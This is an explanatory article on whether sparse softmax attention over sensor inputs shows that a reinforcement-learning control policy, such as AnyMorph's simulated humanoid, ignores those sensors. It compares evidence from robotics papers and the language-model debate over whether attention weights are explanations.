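# Whether sparse attention over sensor inputs shows that a control policy ignores them

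## How a control policy attends to its sensors, and what ignoring one can mean

A control policy is a function that turns sensor readings into actions. For a walking robot in a simulator, the readings include joint angles and velocities, and the actions are the torques that the motors apply. The function is usually a neural network whose internal numbers are set by reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and error. Some of these networks weigh their inputs with an attention mechanism, which gives each sensor a share of a fixed total. In *AnyMorph*, Trabucco, Phielipp and Berseth (2022) concluded that a simulated humanoid's policy ignores most of its sensors because their shares are close to zero, and suggested that this explains why the policy copes with broken sensors. Whether they were right depends on what the shares measure and what "ignores" means.

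### Policies, episodes and return

In *Humanoid*, a standard test environment from the Farama Foundation, a two-legged robot has to walk forward as fast as it can without falling. At every step, the policy receives 348 readings and outputs 17 torques. Of the readings, 45 are positions and velocities of the body and its joints, and the other 303 describe the mass, motion and forces of the body parts. A run, called an episode, ends when the torso is less than one metre or more than two metres above the ground, or after 1,000 steps, which is 15 seconds of simulated time.

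Each step earns a reward. In *Humanoid* this is 5 points for staying upright, plus 1.25 times the forward speed in metres per second, minus small penalties for large torques and hard contacts. The return is the sum of the rewards over the episode. OpenAI's reinforcement learning tutorial *Part 1* describes the goal of training as finding the policy with the highest expected return. A robot that walks at two metres per second collects about 7,500 points before penalties if it lasts the whole episode, and about 750 if it falls after 100 steps.

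The policy runs in a closed loop, in which each torque moves the robot and the movement changes the next readings. A small error in one action may therefore disappear at the next step or grow until the robot falls.

A policy loses nothing by ignoring a reading that never changes. Earlier versions of *Humanoid* included 28 readings that were always zero, and the Farama Foundation removed them because they carried no information, which made training slightly faster. The harder cases are readings that vary and might matter at some point in the walk.

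### How softmax attention weighs the sensors

To use attention, a network first represents each sensor input as a vector called a token. *AnyMorph* gives each individual reading its own token, which combines 32 learned numbers that identify the sensor with 96 numbers computed from its current reading. The network multiplies each token by learned matrices to produce two vectors, a key and a value. The key determines how much weight the token gets, and the value is what the token contributes. The part of the network that uses the information, such as the part that computes the torque at the left knee, produces a query, which is a vector of the same length as the keys.

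Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017), in *Attention Is All You Need*, set out the version that most networks now use. With q for the query, k_j and v_j for the key and value of sensor j, and d for the length of the key vectors, it has three steps:

- The score of sensor j is s_j = (q · k_j) / √d. It is high when the query and the key point in similar directions.
- The softmax function turns the scores into weights: a_j = exp(s_j) / sum_i exp(s_i).
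- The output is the weighted sum of the values, sum_j a_j v_j.

Here is an invented example with four sensors. Real values are vectors, but a single number for each is enough to show the arithmetic.

| Sensor | Score s_j | exp(s_j) | Weight a_j | Value v_j | Contribution a_j v_j |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knee angle | 3 | 20.09 | 0.839 | 0.5 | 0.420 |
| Hip velocity | 1 | 2.72 | 0.114 | −1.0 | −0.114 |
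| Torso height | 0 | 1.00 | 0.042 | 2.0 | 0.084 |
| Foot contact | −2 | 0.14 | 0.006 | 1.0 | 0.006 |

The output is about 0.40, and the knee angle supplies most of it. The foot contact has a weight of about half a percent, so it would look black in a plot of the weights.

A softmax weight can be tiny but never exactly zero, because the exponential of any finite score is positive. Martins and Astudillo (2016) treat this as a limitation in *From Softmax to Sparsemax*. Their alternative, sparsemax, can return exact zeros. For the four scores above, it gives the knee angle a weight of 1 and the other three sensors 0. Softmax gives some weight even to inputs that are irrelevant to the task, as *Sparse and Structured Visual Attention* (2020) points out for regions of an image. An irrelevant sensor would therefore be expected to get a small weight, but no particular value separates the sensors a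 policy uses from the irrelevant ones.

The weights also always sum to one, so each depends on the rest. Suppose the score of the knee angle rises from 3 to 5 and nothing else changes. The weight of the torso height then falls from 0.042 to 0.007, although its own reading, key and value are the same. The average weight falls as the number of sensors grows. The full humanoid in *AnyMorph* has nine limbs with 18 readings each, or 162 in all. If a motor spread its attention evenly over them, every sensor would get a weight of 0.006, as low as that of the foot contact in the table, even though the policy would favour no sensor over any other.

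### Layers, heads and motors that query sensors

A working policy runs several copies of this computation in parallel, called heads, each with its own learned matrices, and combines their outputs. It also stacks the computation in layers, so each layer's output is the next layer's input. Most designs include residual connections, which add a layer's input to its output, so the input also bypasses that layer's attention.

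Some policies have wider bypasses around attention. In *My Body is a Cage*, Kurin, Rocktäschel and colleagues (2020) built a walking policy that also sends each limb's readings straight to the final stage, where the network computes that limb's action. In *DMAP*, Chiappa, Marin Vargas and Mathis (2022) trained a policy to walk with a changing body. Softmax attention summarises the recent history of the sensors for each joint, but each joint's controller also receives the current readings directly. In such networks, a sensor with an attention weight of zero could still affect the motor through the direct connection.

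*AnyMorph* uses the encoder-decoder architecture that Vaswani and colleagues devised for translation. In each of the encoder's three layers, the sensor tokens attend to one another, which mixes information between them. The decoder has one token for each of the humanoid's eight motors, and in each of its three layers these tokens query the encoder's output through cross-attention. Each motor has a row of 162 weights, one for each sensor, and the eight rows form a matrix of 1,296 cells. With two heads in each layer, the network computes six such matrices at every step of the walk. The plot behind the claim about ignored sensors comes from the final layer.

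How much of the input one attention weight covers depends on how the designer divides the input into tokens. In *CroSTAta* (2025), a policy for robot arms, one token per joint action queries tokens that describe the robot's state. In *PolyMorph* (2026), a walking policy for robots of different shapes, one token stands for a whole joint and the link attached to it, including mass, joint position and recent target actions. A low weight on that token applies to the whole bundle and gives no information about any single reading in it. Attention weights also don't always come from a softmax. *The Sensory Neuron as a Transformer* (Tang and Ha, 2021) gives each reading its own small network and combines the results with attention, but it uses tanh instead of softmax in its two tasks without camera images. Those weights can be negative and need not sum to one, so they can't be read as shares.

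### The largest weight in an episode and the average weight

The attention weights change at every step because the readings do. Kurin and colleagues found attention patterns in their walking policy that cycle with the gait. Yu, Yang and colleagues (2023) found something similar in *Identifying Important Sensory Feedback for Learning Locomotion Skills*, where they estimated how strongly each reading influences the actions. When their simulated four-legged robot was recovering its balance, the direction of gravity mattered most while the body flipped over, and the joint positions mattered most once it stood. Describing a whole episode with one number per sensor means combining up to 1,000 weights into one.

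The attention a motor gives a sensor over an episode can be summarized by its largest weight at any step or by its mean weight across all steps. These two measures can rank sensors in opposite orders. Suppose a foot-contact sensor matters only when the robot stumbles, and gets a weight of 0.9 at that one step and 0.001 at the other 999. Its maximum is 0.9 and its mean is 0.0019. A second sensor with a steady weight of 0.05 has a much lower maximum, 0.05, but a mean 26 times as high.

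The maximum is better than the mean for supporting a claim that a policy ignores a sensor. The mean can be low even if the policy occasionally attends heavily to the sensor. A low maximum rules this out throughout that episode, but not in other episodes. If the robot never stumbles during the recording, the sensor in the example has a maximum of 0.001.

Trabucco and colleagues plotted the maximum weight over one episode, so the rows no longer sum to one, and a dark cell is a motor-sensor pair whose weight stayed low throughout. To decide which sensors to break first in their robustness test, they ranked them by the mean weight, taken over the steps and then over all the motors. Averaging over the motors hides a brief spike even further. If only one of the eight motors has a brief spike in its weight on the foot contact, the overall mean is 0.0011, compared with 0.0010 for a sensor whose weight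 never exceeds 0.001 for any motor.

### Four things that "ignoring a sensor" can mean

The sentence "the policy ignores this sensor" can make any of four claims:

- The sensor's attention weight is low.
- Changing the sensor's reading does not change the action.
- Losing the sensor does not lower the return.
- A faulty reading from the sensor does no harm.

A weight can be low while the reading still controls the action. In the table above, the foot contact has a score of −2. Suppose that this is its score while the foot is in the air, and that on landing the reading changes the key so that the score jumps to 3. The weight goes from 0.006 to 0.46, and the output from 0.40 to 0.67. Anyone who looked only at the steps before the landing would have found a low weight and an action that depends on the sensor all the same. (A large value vector, or mixing between layers, can have a similar effect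 without any jump in the weight.)

A policy's action can depend on a sensor's token even when it doesn't depend on the sensor's reading. The token encodes both which sensor it belongs to and what that sensor reads. After training, the network might use only the identity part of the torso-height token, as a constant that helps set the torque. Changes in the measured height would then not alter the action. But deleting the token would also remove the constant, and the remaining weights would increase to make up for the lost weight. The output in the table would drop from 0.40 to 0.33, which may be enough to make the robot fall.

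Conversely, a sensor can affect the action without contributing to the return. Beechey, Smith and Şimşek (2023), in *Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values*, give the example of an agent at a junction where the left and right turns lead to equally short routes. The agent turns left if it sees a road sign and right if it does not, but it would do just as well without the sign.

"Losing the sensor" can mean training a policy without it or removing it from a policy that trained with it. Yu and colleagues started from 64 readings of nine types and found that policies trained on only four of the types performed about as well as policies trained on all nine. *Acrobotics* (2025) reports a comparable test on a four-legged robot, with one input at a time set to zero during training. Performance fell quickly without the body's linear velocity, the joint positions or the previous action.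 Both experiments measure whether the task can be learned without a sensor. A claim that a policy ignores a sensor is about whether a policy trained with that sensor could now do without it, which neither experiment measures.

Removing a sensor reading from a trained policy is awkward. A common method is to replace the reading with a fixed number such as zero, but Beechey, Smith and Şimşek (2025), in *A Theoretical Framework for Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values*, argue that a policy cannot be expected to treat that number as missing data unless it was trained to. Setting torso height to zero, for example, gives the network a reading that matches a robot lying on the floor, so the experimenter has simulated a fault rather than removed the sensor.

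The difference between a missing sensor and a faulty one matters most when sensors duplicate each other, because the policy can work without either one, but a wrong reading from one can still corrupt its output. Suppose a policy attends only to two height sensors with equal scores, both reading 1.4 metres, and uses the readings themselves as values. Its output is 1.4. If one token is removed, the other gets all the weight and the output is still 1.4. If one sensor instead sticks at zero, the output is 0.7, which is below the height at which *Humanoid* counts the robot as fallen.

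Tang and Ha's results include a real case of this kind, in a task where the policy has to swing up and balance a pole on a cart. An ordinary network without attention averaged 593 whether it trained on the five sensor readings or on ten inputs that held each reading twice, so the copies were unnecessary. But when Tang and Ha replaced the copies with random noise, the score of the network trained on ten inputs fell to 137, even though all five original readings still arrived intact. Their attention-based policy, which had trained on five readings, scored 471 with the duplicates and 461 with the noise. Scores varied widely between episodes in all of these tests, but the ordinary network's score fell far more than the attention-based policy's. Its scores are direct evidence that noise in the extra channels did the attention-based policy little harm, so nobody had to infer this from its weights.

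Researchers can read the attention weights directly from the network, so they rarely doubt the first of the four claims. They disagree about how many of the other three follow from it: that the sensor's reading does not affect the action, that the policy does not need the sensor, and that a fault in the sensor would do no harm.

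## The view that near-zero attention shows a sensor is ignored

The most trusting view is that if a sensor's weight stays close to zero for a whole episode, so does its contribution to the weighted sum. Its reading then can't affect the action, the policy can do without it, and a fault in it does no harm. Trabucco and colleagues reasoned along these lines about their simulated humanoid. They also deliberately broke their robots' sensors and measured the return, which supports their case better than a plot alone could.

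### The AnyMorph policy and its attention plot

*AnyMorph* is meant to control robots of many shapes with a single network. Earlier methods required an engineer to describe each new body by hand. Trabucco and colleagues had the network learn the description instead. During training, the learned part of each token comes to encode what its sensor measures and where. Because every reading has its own token, a robot with more sensors produces a longer sequence for the same network. In the largest task, one policy learns to control 32 bodies, a mix of cheetahs, walkers, humanoids and hoppers.

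Trabucco and colleagues trained the policy with TD3, a reinforcement learning algorithm that learns two estimates of the future return and uses the lower one to set the target for both, which guards against overestimation. They did not use dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training so that it learns to work without them. In a blog post about the work, they add that they trained the policy without sensor noise or any other model of breakage. Both omissions help their argument, because a policy trained with missing or noisy information may be robust for that reason alone.

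Most of the cells are dark in the attention plot, which comes from one humanoid body in one trial. Trabucco and colleagues conclude from this that the policy ignores many of its sensors. They call it a "promising hypothesis" that this also explains why the policy copes with broken sensors. They are less careful on their conference slides, where they put the sentence "Automatically discovers which sensors can be ignored!" next to the robustness result. The blog post has similar wording.

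The slide's claim is larger than the plot can support. Whether a policy ignores a sensor depends on how it computes its actions, but saying that the sensor can be ignored means that the robot would walk as well without it, or with a faulty one, and only the return can show that.

### How a policy could afford to ignore most of its sensors

There are good reasons to expect that a humanoid could walk while using only a fraction of its 162 readings.

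A walking robot's sensor readings overlap heavily. The shin's position, for example, follows from the thigh's position and the knee's angle, so a policy that attends to those two has little need to attend to the shin. *Attention-Privileged Reinforcement Learning* (2019), which trains camera-based policies with attention, appears to show this in a task where a robot arm reaches for a target. The method encouraged sparse attention, and the policy learned to attend to every other link of the arm. The paper's explanation is that the state of a skipped link can be inferred from its neighbours. The same policy also gave little attention to distracting objects, and it was robust to them.

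Some of the humanoid's readings also never change while it walks, such as the limb types and joint ranges listed in *AnyMorph*. The learned part of each token already identifies its sensor, so these constants probably add little once the policy is controlling a particular body. This makes it more plausible that the dark cells mark ignored sensors, but also less impressive, since some of those cells may belong to readings that no policy would need.

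Some network designs also support this view better than others. In the walking policies of Kurin and colleagues and of Chiappa and colleagues, sensor readings can bypass the attention layers and still reach the motors. In an encoder-decoder such as *AnyMorph*, a motor's token starts without any sensor information and gets all of it through cross-attention. If a sensor's token had a tiny weight in every cross-attention matrix at every step, little of what that token holds could reach the motors, unless its value vector were unusually large. The sensor's reading could still reach them through other tokens, because the encoder mixes information between tokens before cross-attention.

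The published plot doesn't show that a sensor is ignored, however, because it covers only the last of three decoder layers. A motor's token carries forward what it picked up in the first two, so a sensor that gets near-zero attention in the last layer may already have contributed.

### Breaking the least-attended sensors first

If the policy ignores the sensors with near-zero attention, replacing their readings with nonsense should not change the walk. Trabucco and colleagues ran a similar experiment. They replaced the readings of a growing share of the sensors with random numbers, drawn from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and recorded the average return at each share. They tested eight tasks, with four independent training runs for each.

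*AnyMorph* compares its own policy with two earlier methods when some sensors are broken. One is Amorpheus, the walking policy from *My Body is a Cage*. The other is Shared Modular Policies, which runs a copy of one small network at every limb and passes messages between neighbouring limbs. The paper plots each method's return against the share of broken sensors and measures the area under the curve. AnyMorph's policy has the largest area.

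The area under the curve depends on both robustness and ordinary skill. Suppose one policy starts with a return of 4,000 and another with 2,000, and both fall linearly to zero as the share of broken sensors rises to 100%. The first has twice the area of the second, although both have lost the same fraction of their return at every point. This matters here because *AnyMorph* also outperformed the earlier methods with intact sensors. On the slides, Trabucco and colleagues provide a better comparison by reporting returns relative to each policy's starting point. With half of the sensors corrupted, *AnyMorph* kept 50% of its original performance and prior work kept 13%.

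Trabucco and colleagues report in an appendix that the sensors with the lowest mean attention failed first. The experiment therefore partly tests the claim that low attention means a sensor is ignored. If the claim is right, the return should stay level while noise affects only the ignored sensors, and should fall only when noise reaches the sensors that the policy uses.

On the slide's figures, the return did not stay level for long enough. By the halfway point, the noise had reached only the half of the sensors with the lowest mean attention. A policy that ignored all of these would have kept nearly all of its return, and this one lost half. There are several ways to reconcile that with a mostly dark plot:

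- The 50% may be an average over tasks, and other bodies may use more of their sensors than the humanoid does.
- Averaging over all the motors can give a sensor a low rank even though one motor depends on it.
- The noise itself may have raised the weights of the broken sensors, which a plot made with working sensors can't show.

Whichever of these holds, the ranking didn't pick out a half of the sensors that could fail without harm. The figures fit the weaker claim that the policy depends less on some sensors than on others and that attention gives some indication of which.

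Even the weaker claim needs a comparison that the experiment lacks. Keeping 50% of the return after losing the least-attended half is good evidence for the ranking only if losing a random half would have been worse. If a random half had also left 50%, the attention weights would have told the experimenters nothing about which sensors mattered. Corrupting the most-attended sensors first would be informative as well, since the return should then collapse almost at once. With only one order, the curve shows that the policy tolerates some noise, and leaves open whether attention has anything to do with it. (A full test needs other controls too, which come later.)

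A further problem with the comparison to the two earlier methods, Shared Modular Policies and Amorpheus, is that all three policies most likely lost the same sensors in the same order. The appendix describes only one order, taken from the attention of "our Transformer policy". Neither earlier method could have supplied an equivalent order, because Shared Modular Policies has no attention weights, and Amorpheus has one token for each limb, so its weights can't rank the readings within a limb.

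If so, the test favoured *AnyMorph*. For example, two policies might each depend on 40 of the 162 readings and ignore the other 122, but not depend on the same 40. If 81 sensors are corrupted, starting with those the first policy attends to least, and its attention is a good guide to what it uses, then it loses none of its 40. The second policy loses about 20 of its own if the sensors it uses are unrelated to the first policy's ranking. The first would look far more robust, although both ignore the same number of sensors. Policies that learn the same walk probably rely on some of the same sensors, which would shrink the advantage. But part of the gap between 50% and 13% could come from the order of corruption, and the published results don't show how much.

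### Adding noise channels to a pole-balancing policy

Tang and Ha's pole-balancing policy is a second case of attention alongside robustness to noise. It averaged 472 with its five real inputs alone and 461 with five noise channels added. Tang and Ha ran 1,000 episodes of each, and scores varied so much between episodes that each average is uncertain by about 13 points, so the 11-point difference could easily be due to chance.

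Two details of the set-up weaken this as evidence that the policy ignored the noise. The first is that the noise was weak, with a standard deviation of 0.1, a tenth of what Trabucco and colleagues used. This policy uses the raw readings as values, and its tanh weights lie between −1 and 1, so even at full weight a noise channel would typically add no more than about 0.1 to an output. By comparison, the cosine of the pole's angle, one of the real inputs, is close to 1 when the pole is upright. Noise this weak might do little damage even to a policy that paid full attention to it.

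Tang and Ha also corrected for the number of inputs. Tanh weights don't have to sum to one, so the output of the attention layer grows as channels are added. To compensate, they multiplied that output by 0.5 whenever the policy had ten inputs. When the extra channels are copies of the real ones, this restores the original output exactly, because every term in the sum appears twice. When the extra channels are noise, it halves the contribution of the real sensors. If the policy gave the noise no weight, it was balancing the pole on a signal half as strong as the one it had trained with. The policy evidently tolerates large changes in its attention layer's output, so it could keep balancing the pole despite some noise, whether or not it ignored the noisy channels.

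### Attention as a bottleneck in Atari games

*Towards Interpretable Reinforcement Learning Using Attention Augmented Agents* (Mott, Zoran and colleagues, 2019) makes a more developed argument for reading attention maps. It describes policies trained to play 57 Atari games from the screen image, using a network designed to make attention an explicit bottleneck. A first stage turns the image into a grid of 27 by 20 cells, each with a key and a value. Instead of receiving this grid, the stage that chooses the action produces four queries and receives four weighted sums, each a vector of 184 numbers. Its only other new inputs at that step are the last action and reward. The queries depend only on the network's memory of earlier steps, so it computes them before it has processed the current frame.

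When Mott and colleagues looked at the maps, the unattended areas had weights very close to zero. They inferred that little information from those areas enters the sums, which is the same inference that Trabucco and colleagues made about the humanoid. But they went on to check it by intervening on the weights. At every step, they set to zero any weight below a tenth of the largest one in that head, rescaled the rest to sum to one, and let the policy play on. They ran 15 episodes with the cut-off and 15 without it in each of four games. With the cut-off, the policies scored the following percentages of their normal score:

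| Game | Score with small weights removed |
|---|---|
| Breakout | 88% ± 11% |
| Ms. Pac-Man | 89% ± 13% |
| Seaquest | 116% ± 29% |
| Space Invaders | 98% ± 12% |

The result could easily have been different. Applying the same cut-off to the four-sensor table in the previous section would remove the torso height and the foot contact, which together receive less than 5% of the weight. The output would still fall from about 0.40 to 0.32, because the torso height has a large value. The Atari policies kept playing for whole games despite changes of this kind. The test rules out a collapse, but its margins of error are too wide to rule out a loss of a tenth or more in Breakout or Ms. Pac-Man.

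Mott and colleagues also blurred the image at one small spot at a time and measured how much the policy's output changed. The sensitive spots matched the attention map well in the frames they show. In Seaquest, they pasted an extra enemy fish into the image at a place where none appears in training. The policy attended to the fish, moved towards it and fired. The fish existed only in the image, so the shot had no effect, and the policy turned back and fired again. This shows that what the policy attends to can drive its actions, but not that what it leaves unattended has no effect. Mott and colleagues caution that the maps may not fully explain a decision.

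The Atari results lend some support to the reading of the *AnyMorph* plot, but the two cases differ in two ways. First, the Atari policy has one attention stage, and the maps cover all four of its heads, whereas the humanoid's plot covers one layer of three. Second, removing a weight is milder than corrupting a sensor, because it only stops a cell from contributing, whereas a corrupted image gives the cell a new key that may attract attention. In both networks, information also spreads before the attention that the maps depict. Each cell of the Atari grid already includes some information from its neighbours and from earlier frames, so the pixels under a dark cell may still have influenced the policy.

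### Masking the most- and least-attended variables

*CVTA* (Joshi and Hauskrecht, 2026), a recent forecasting paper, includes the comparison missing from the *AnyMorph* experiment. It presents a model that predicts the next measurement in irregular records, such as hospital patients' vital signs and laboratory results. Joshi and Hauskrecht wanted to use the model's attention weights as explanations, so they tested whether the weights reflect what drives the predictions. Using a set of patient records with 37 variables, they set the weights of either the three most-attended or the three least-attended variables to zero for each prediction and rescaled the remaining weights.

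Masking the three most-attended variables raised the mean squared error by 0.0417. The model's normal error on these data is about 0.0023, so the error grew to roughly 19 times its usual size. Masking the three least-attended variables changed it by −0.0000112, an improvement of about half a percent. Results for individual variables follow the same pattern, though the size of the effect differs a great deal:

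| Variable predicted | Normal error (× 0.001) | Three most-attended masked | Three least-attended masked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oxygen saturation | 1.52 | 199.62 | 1.51 |
| Sodium | 1.02 | 47.92 | 1.02 |
| Heart rate | 1.27 | 3.45 | 1.27 |
| Albumin | 19.67 | 74.42 | 19.93 |
| Troponin I | 63.79 | 75.94 | 64.02 |

For this model, then, the attention ranking does reflect which variables matter, at least at its two ends. Joshi and Hauskrecht conclude that the weights are faithful to the prediction. But the claim that the humanoid's policy ignores *most* of its sensors also needs evidence about the middle of the ranking. Masking three variables at each end leaves 31 of the 37 untested, and testing those would show where the unimportant variables end and the useful ones begin.

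The forecasting model's design also makes its weights easier to trust than those of *AnyMorph*. It has no encoder that mixes the variables before the attention step, so the weight on sodium applies only to sodium. The keys depend on whether and how long ago a variable was measured, but not on the measured value, so a wrong reading can't change its own weight. In *AnyMorph*, each key comes from a token that includes the reading, so a sensor could get more attention when broken than when working.

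However, the model adds its attention results to the last reading of the variable it is predicting, so that reading enters the forecast directly even if its attention weight is zero. Masking therefore shows how much a variable contributes *through attention*, which in this model is less than its total influence.

Finally, each forecast is independent of the others, whereas a walking policy's actions affect the situation it faces next. An error of half a percent is negligible in a forecast, but small errors can grow in a closed loop, so a low attention weight has to be harmless over a thousand consecutive steps.

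### Robot policies in 2025 and 2026

Robotics researchers still read attention weights as a record of what a policy uses. The survey of related work in *SABER* (2026) reports that walking policies increasingly use attention over points of the terrain. In one policy it covers, from *Attention-Based Map Encoding for Learning Generalized Legged Locomotion* (2025), a legged robot uses its body readings to query a height map of the ground around it. The points with high weights are where the robot is about to put its feet, although it was not trained to mark them. This is good evidence that high attention falls on useful inputs, but weaker evidence that the rest of the map goes unused, since a policy might also need a rough idea of the surrounding slope.

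*On the Importance of Tactile Sensing for Imitation Learning* (2025) comes closer to the claim about ignored sensors. It describes a robot arm that learns to strike a match from camera images, touch sensors and proprioception (the readings of its own joints). The paper presents the attention weights as showing how much each input contributes to the action. The camera has the most weight while the arm approaches the striking surface, and the touch sensors have the most once the match makes contact. Proprioception has low weight throughout. The shift from vision to touch makes physical sense because the touch sensors have nothing to measure before contact, and this makes the weights as a whole somewhat more credible.

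Low attention to proprioception wouldn't establish that the arm could do without it. In *Blackout vs. Freeze*, Suh, Han and colleagues (2026) trained versions of two large models with and without proprioception. The models control robot arms from camera images and written instructions. With working cameras, the two versions of one model, π0.5, succeeded in 95.3% and 94.7% of simulated episodes. When the camera on the robot's wrist went black at the start of the episode, the version with proprioception still succeeded in 21.3% of episodes and the version without it in none. Because the two versions were trained separately, the result doesn't show how much either relied on a given input. But it does show that an input can look dispensable while everything works and become valuable when another sensor fails. Attention weights from a normal episode, such as those from the match-striking arm or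 the humanoid, can't rule this out.

Other researchers use low attention as a reason to delete inputs. Large robot models are slow, and a common way to speed them up is to discard some of the image tokens partway through the network. *SAFE-Pruner* (2026) describes the usual method, which ranks image tokens by how much attention they receive from the action tokens at one layer, keeps the highest-ranked and permanently drops the rest. In tests on the robot model OpenVLA-OFT, pruning by the attention of an early layer alone removed tokens that were central to the task, and the losses rose sharply as the pruning became more aggressive. Low attention at one layer therefore doesn't show that the model has no use for a token. The *AnyMorph* plot has the same limitation, because it shows only the last layer.

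*Generalized Locomotion in Out-of-distribution Conditions with Robust Transformer* (2025) bears on the second half of the hypothesis, that a policy's attention explains its robustness. It compares two versions of a walking policy that attends to patches of a terrain map. One version trained with the patches' position labels randomly removed, and the other always had them. With a clean map, both attended mainly to terrain similar to the ground near the robot's body. With some patches set to zero, the version that always had the labels kept attending to the same places, including the zeroed patches. The version trained with labels randomly removed, which was more robust, shifted its attention to intact patches.

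Attention also makes this policy robust, but by a different mechanism from the one proposed for the humanoid, which is supposed to be safe because its policy never attended to the sensors that broke. The robust policy here was using the lost patches and switched to others when they disappeared. A plot of its attention weights from an episode with a clean map would have been misleading about which inputs it would use during the fault.

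## The view that attention weights are poor evidence of what a model uses

Many researchers don't accept attention weights as evidence of what a model uses. Most of their case comes from language processing, where a dispute over what the weights mean began in 2019. The strong form of the sceptical view is that a weight, high or low, supports no conclusion about whether a model relies on an input until an experiment confirms that conclusion.

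People draw two inferences from attention weights. The first is that an input with a high weight drove the model's decision, and the second is that the model ignores an input with a low weight. Either inference can fail while the other holds. If a policy gives a large weight to a sensor that makes no difference, and all the sensors with low weights are useless too, only the first inference fails. If a sensor with a tiny weight keeps the robot upright, and every sensor with a high weight also matters, only the second fails.

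Most of the debate has been about high weights, because researchers wanted to show which words explained a decision. The claim that the *AnyMorph* policy ignores most of its sensors depends instead on inferring from low weights that the policy doesn't use those inputs. Some of the sceptics' best-known results therefore have little bearing on the claim, while others weaken it more than they first appear to.

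### Changing the attention without changing the prediction

Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, trained networks to classify texts, answer questions and judge whether one sentence follows from another. Most of the networks were BiLSTMs, which read a text in both directions, followed by a single attention layer. The vector that a BiLSTM passes to the attention layer for each word also holds information about the words around it.

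Jain and Wallace first compared attention with two other measures of a word's importance: the gradient, which is how strongly the output responds to a small change in the input, and the change in the output when they left the word out. They compared the rankings using Kendall's tau, which is 1 if two rankings agree completely and 0 if they are unrelated. The average tau between attention and gradients ranged from 0.08 to 0.47 for the BiLSTMs, depending on the task, and from 0.48 to 0.84 for simpler networks that process each word separately before the attention layer.

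Low attention weights can correctly identify the sensors a policy ignores even when Kendall's tau is low. Suppose 20 of the humanoid's 162 sensors matter, and they have the 20 highest weights, in the same order as their effects. The other 142 have tiny weights and tiny effects, and the order of their weights is unrelated to the order of their effects. Attention then separates the useful sensors from the useless ones perfectly, but tau is only about 0.23, because about three-quarters of all pairs consist of two useless sensors.

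Jain and Wallace acknowledge that irrelevant words may add noise to tau, but reply that such noise should also have lowered the agreement between gradients and leaving words out, which was considerably higher. This reply is not decisive, because both methods measure effects on the output and so could agree about the order of even negligible effects.

In further experiments, Jain and Wallace changed the attention weights and left the rest of the trained network alone. They shuffled the weights among the words 100 times for each text, and in many cases the prediction barely changed, even when one word had started with a large weight. They also searched for weights that differed as much as possible from the originals while changing the output only slightly, by at most 0.01 for text classification. One network classified a film review as negative while attending to the word "waste", and it made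 essentially the same prediction when its attention was moved to "was". The main exception was recognising diabetes from hospital notes, where changing the weights did change the prediction for patients who had the disease, probably because a few telling words identify them.

These experiments focused on high weights, but their likely explanation also matters for low ones. If the network can make the same prediction from the vector at "was", that vector probably already contains the tone of the whole review, because the BiLSTM has spread it across the words. Information from "waste" could then reach the output through "was", even if "waste" had no weight. The mixing in *AnyMorph*'s encoder could carry a sensor's reading to a motor in the same way.

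Networks sometimes attend to commas and full stops, which seem to have no bearing on the task. Bai, Liang and colleagues (2020) showed in *Why Attentions May Not Be Interpretable?* that the pattern of weights can itself carry information that later layers use. For instance, a walking policy might attend to a constant, such as a joint's range, whenever the robot tips forward. The constant would have a high weight, but the useful information would come from the readings that moved the attention there, and those could have low weights.

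### Whether attention has to be the only explanation

The best-known reply is *Attention is not not Explanation* (2019) by Wiegreffe and Pinter. They found the weak correlations with gradients convincing but objected to the altered weights, which Jain and Wallace had set by hand, separately for each text, without showing that any trained network would produce them. An average film review in the data has 179 words, each with its own weight, and only one output to preserve, so it is unsurprising that many combinations of weights work.

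Wiegreffe and Pinter also checked whether the tasks needed attention by retraining the BiLSTMs with equal weights on every word and comparing F1 scores, a measure of accuracy that is 1 for a perfect classifier. The score fell by less than 0.01 on two news-sorting tasks. Shuffling the weights could hardly do much damage there, so they dropped both tasks. Equal weights lowered the score from 0.775 to 0.706 on the diabetes task, so the learned weights mattered more there.

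They then tested whether the weights contain useful information about the words. They took the attention weights from a trained BiLSTM and imposed them on a simpler network that sees each word on its own. For comparison, they tried equal weights, weights that the simple network learned for itself, and weights from an "adversary". The adversary was a complete network that they had trained to make similar predictions with attention as different as possible from the original. The simple network achieved these F1 scores:

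| Source of the weights | Diabetes | Anaemia | Film sentences | Film reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | 0.404 | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.863 |
| Learned by the simple network | 0.699 | 0.920 | 0.817 | 0.888 |
| Original BiLSTM | 0.753 | 0.931 | 0.824 | 0.905 |
| Adversary | 0.503 | 0.932 | 0.592 | 0.700 |

The original weights were better than equal weights in all four tasks, and much better than the adversary's in three. They evidently pick out words that are useful even to a network that didn't produce the weights. Wiegreffe and Pinter conclude that attention can provide *an* explanation of a prediction without being *the* explanation.

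Wiegreffe and Pinter's defence supports a moderate version of the inference from high weights, but not the claim that a policy ignores the sensors its attention leaves out. That claim means that no correct explanation of the policy's actions includes those sensors. The defence treats attention as only one of several possible explanations, so another may include them.

Later defences tend to have the same gap. *Explainable Statute Prediction via Attention-based Model and LLM Prompting* (2025), which predicts the laws relevant to a court case, repeats the argument that attention gives partial transparency. It checks this by removing the sentences with the most attention and seeing how the predictions change. This tests whether those sentences matter, but not whether the others do.

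### Deleting weights from trained classifiers

Deleting attention weights is a more direct test than rearranging them. In *Is Attention Interpretable?* (2019), Serrano and Smith tested networks that sort texts into five or ten classes, such as ratings or topics. They set chosen weights in the final attention layer to zero, rescaled the others to sum to one, and reran the last stage of the network.

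The first test used networks that attend to whole sentences, usually ten or fewer in a text. Deleting the most-attended sentence changed the decision in only about 9% to 14% of texts, depending on the dataset. Deleting a random sentence changed it less often. Attention weights therefore gave some indication of which sentences mattered, but most decisions didn't depend on the most-attended one.

Serrano and Smith next deleted attention weights from the highest down until the decision changed, and compared this order with others. Ranking the weights by gradient often changed the decision with fewer deletions than ranking them by attention. In every network with an encoder that mixes information between words, this happened in at least 1.6 times as many texts as the reverse. Some of these networks attend to hundreds of individual words, and their decisions often didn't change until a large share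 of the words' weights had been deleted. They write that changing a decision often required "digging deep into the small attention weights".

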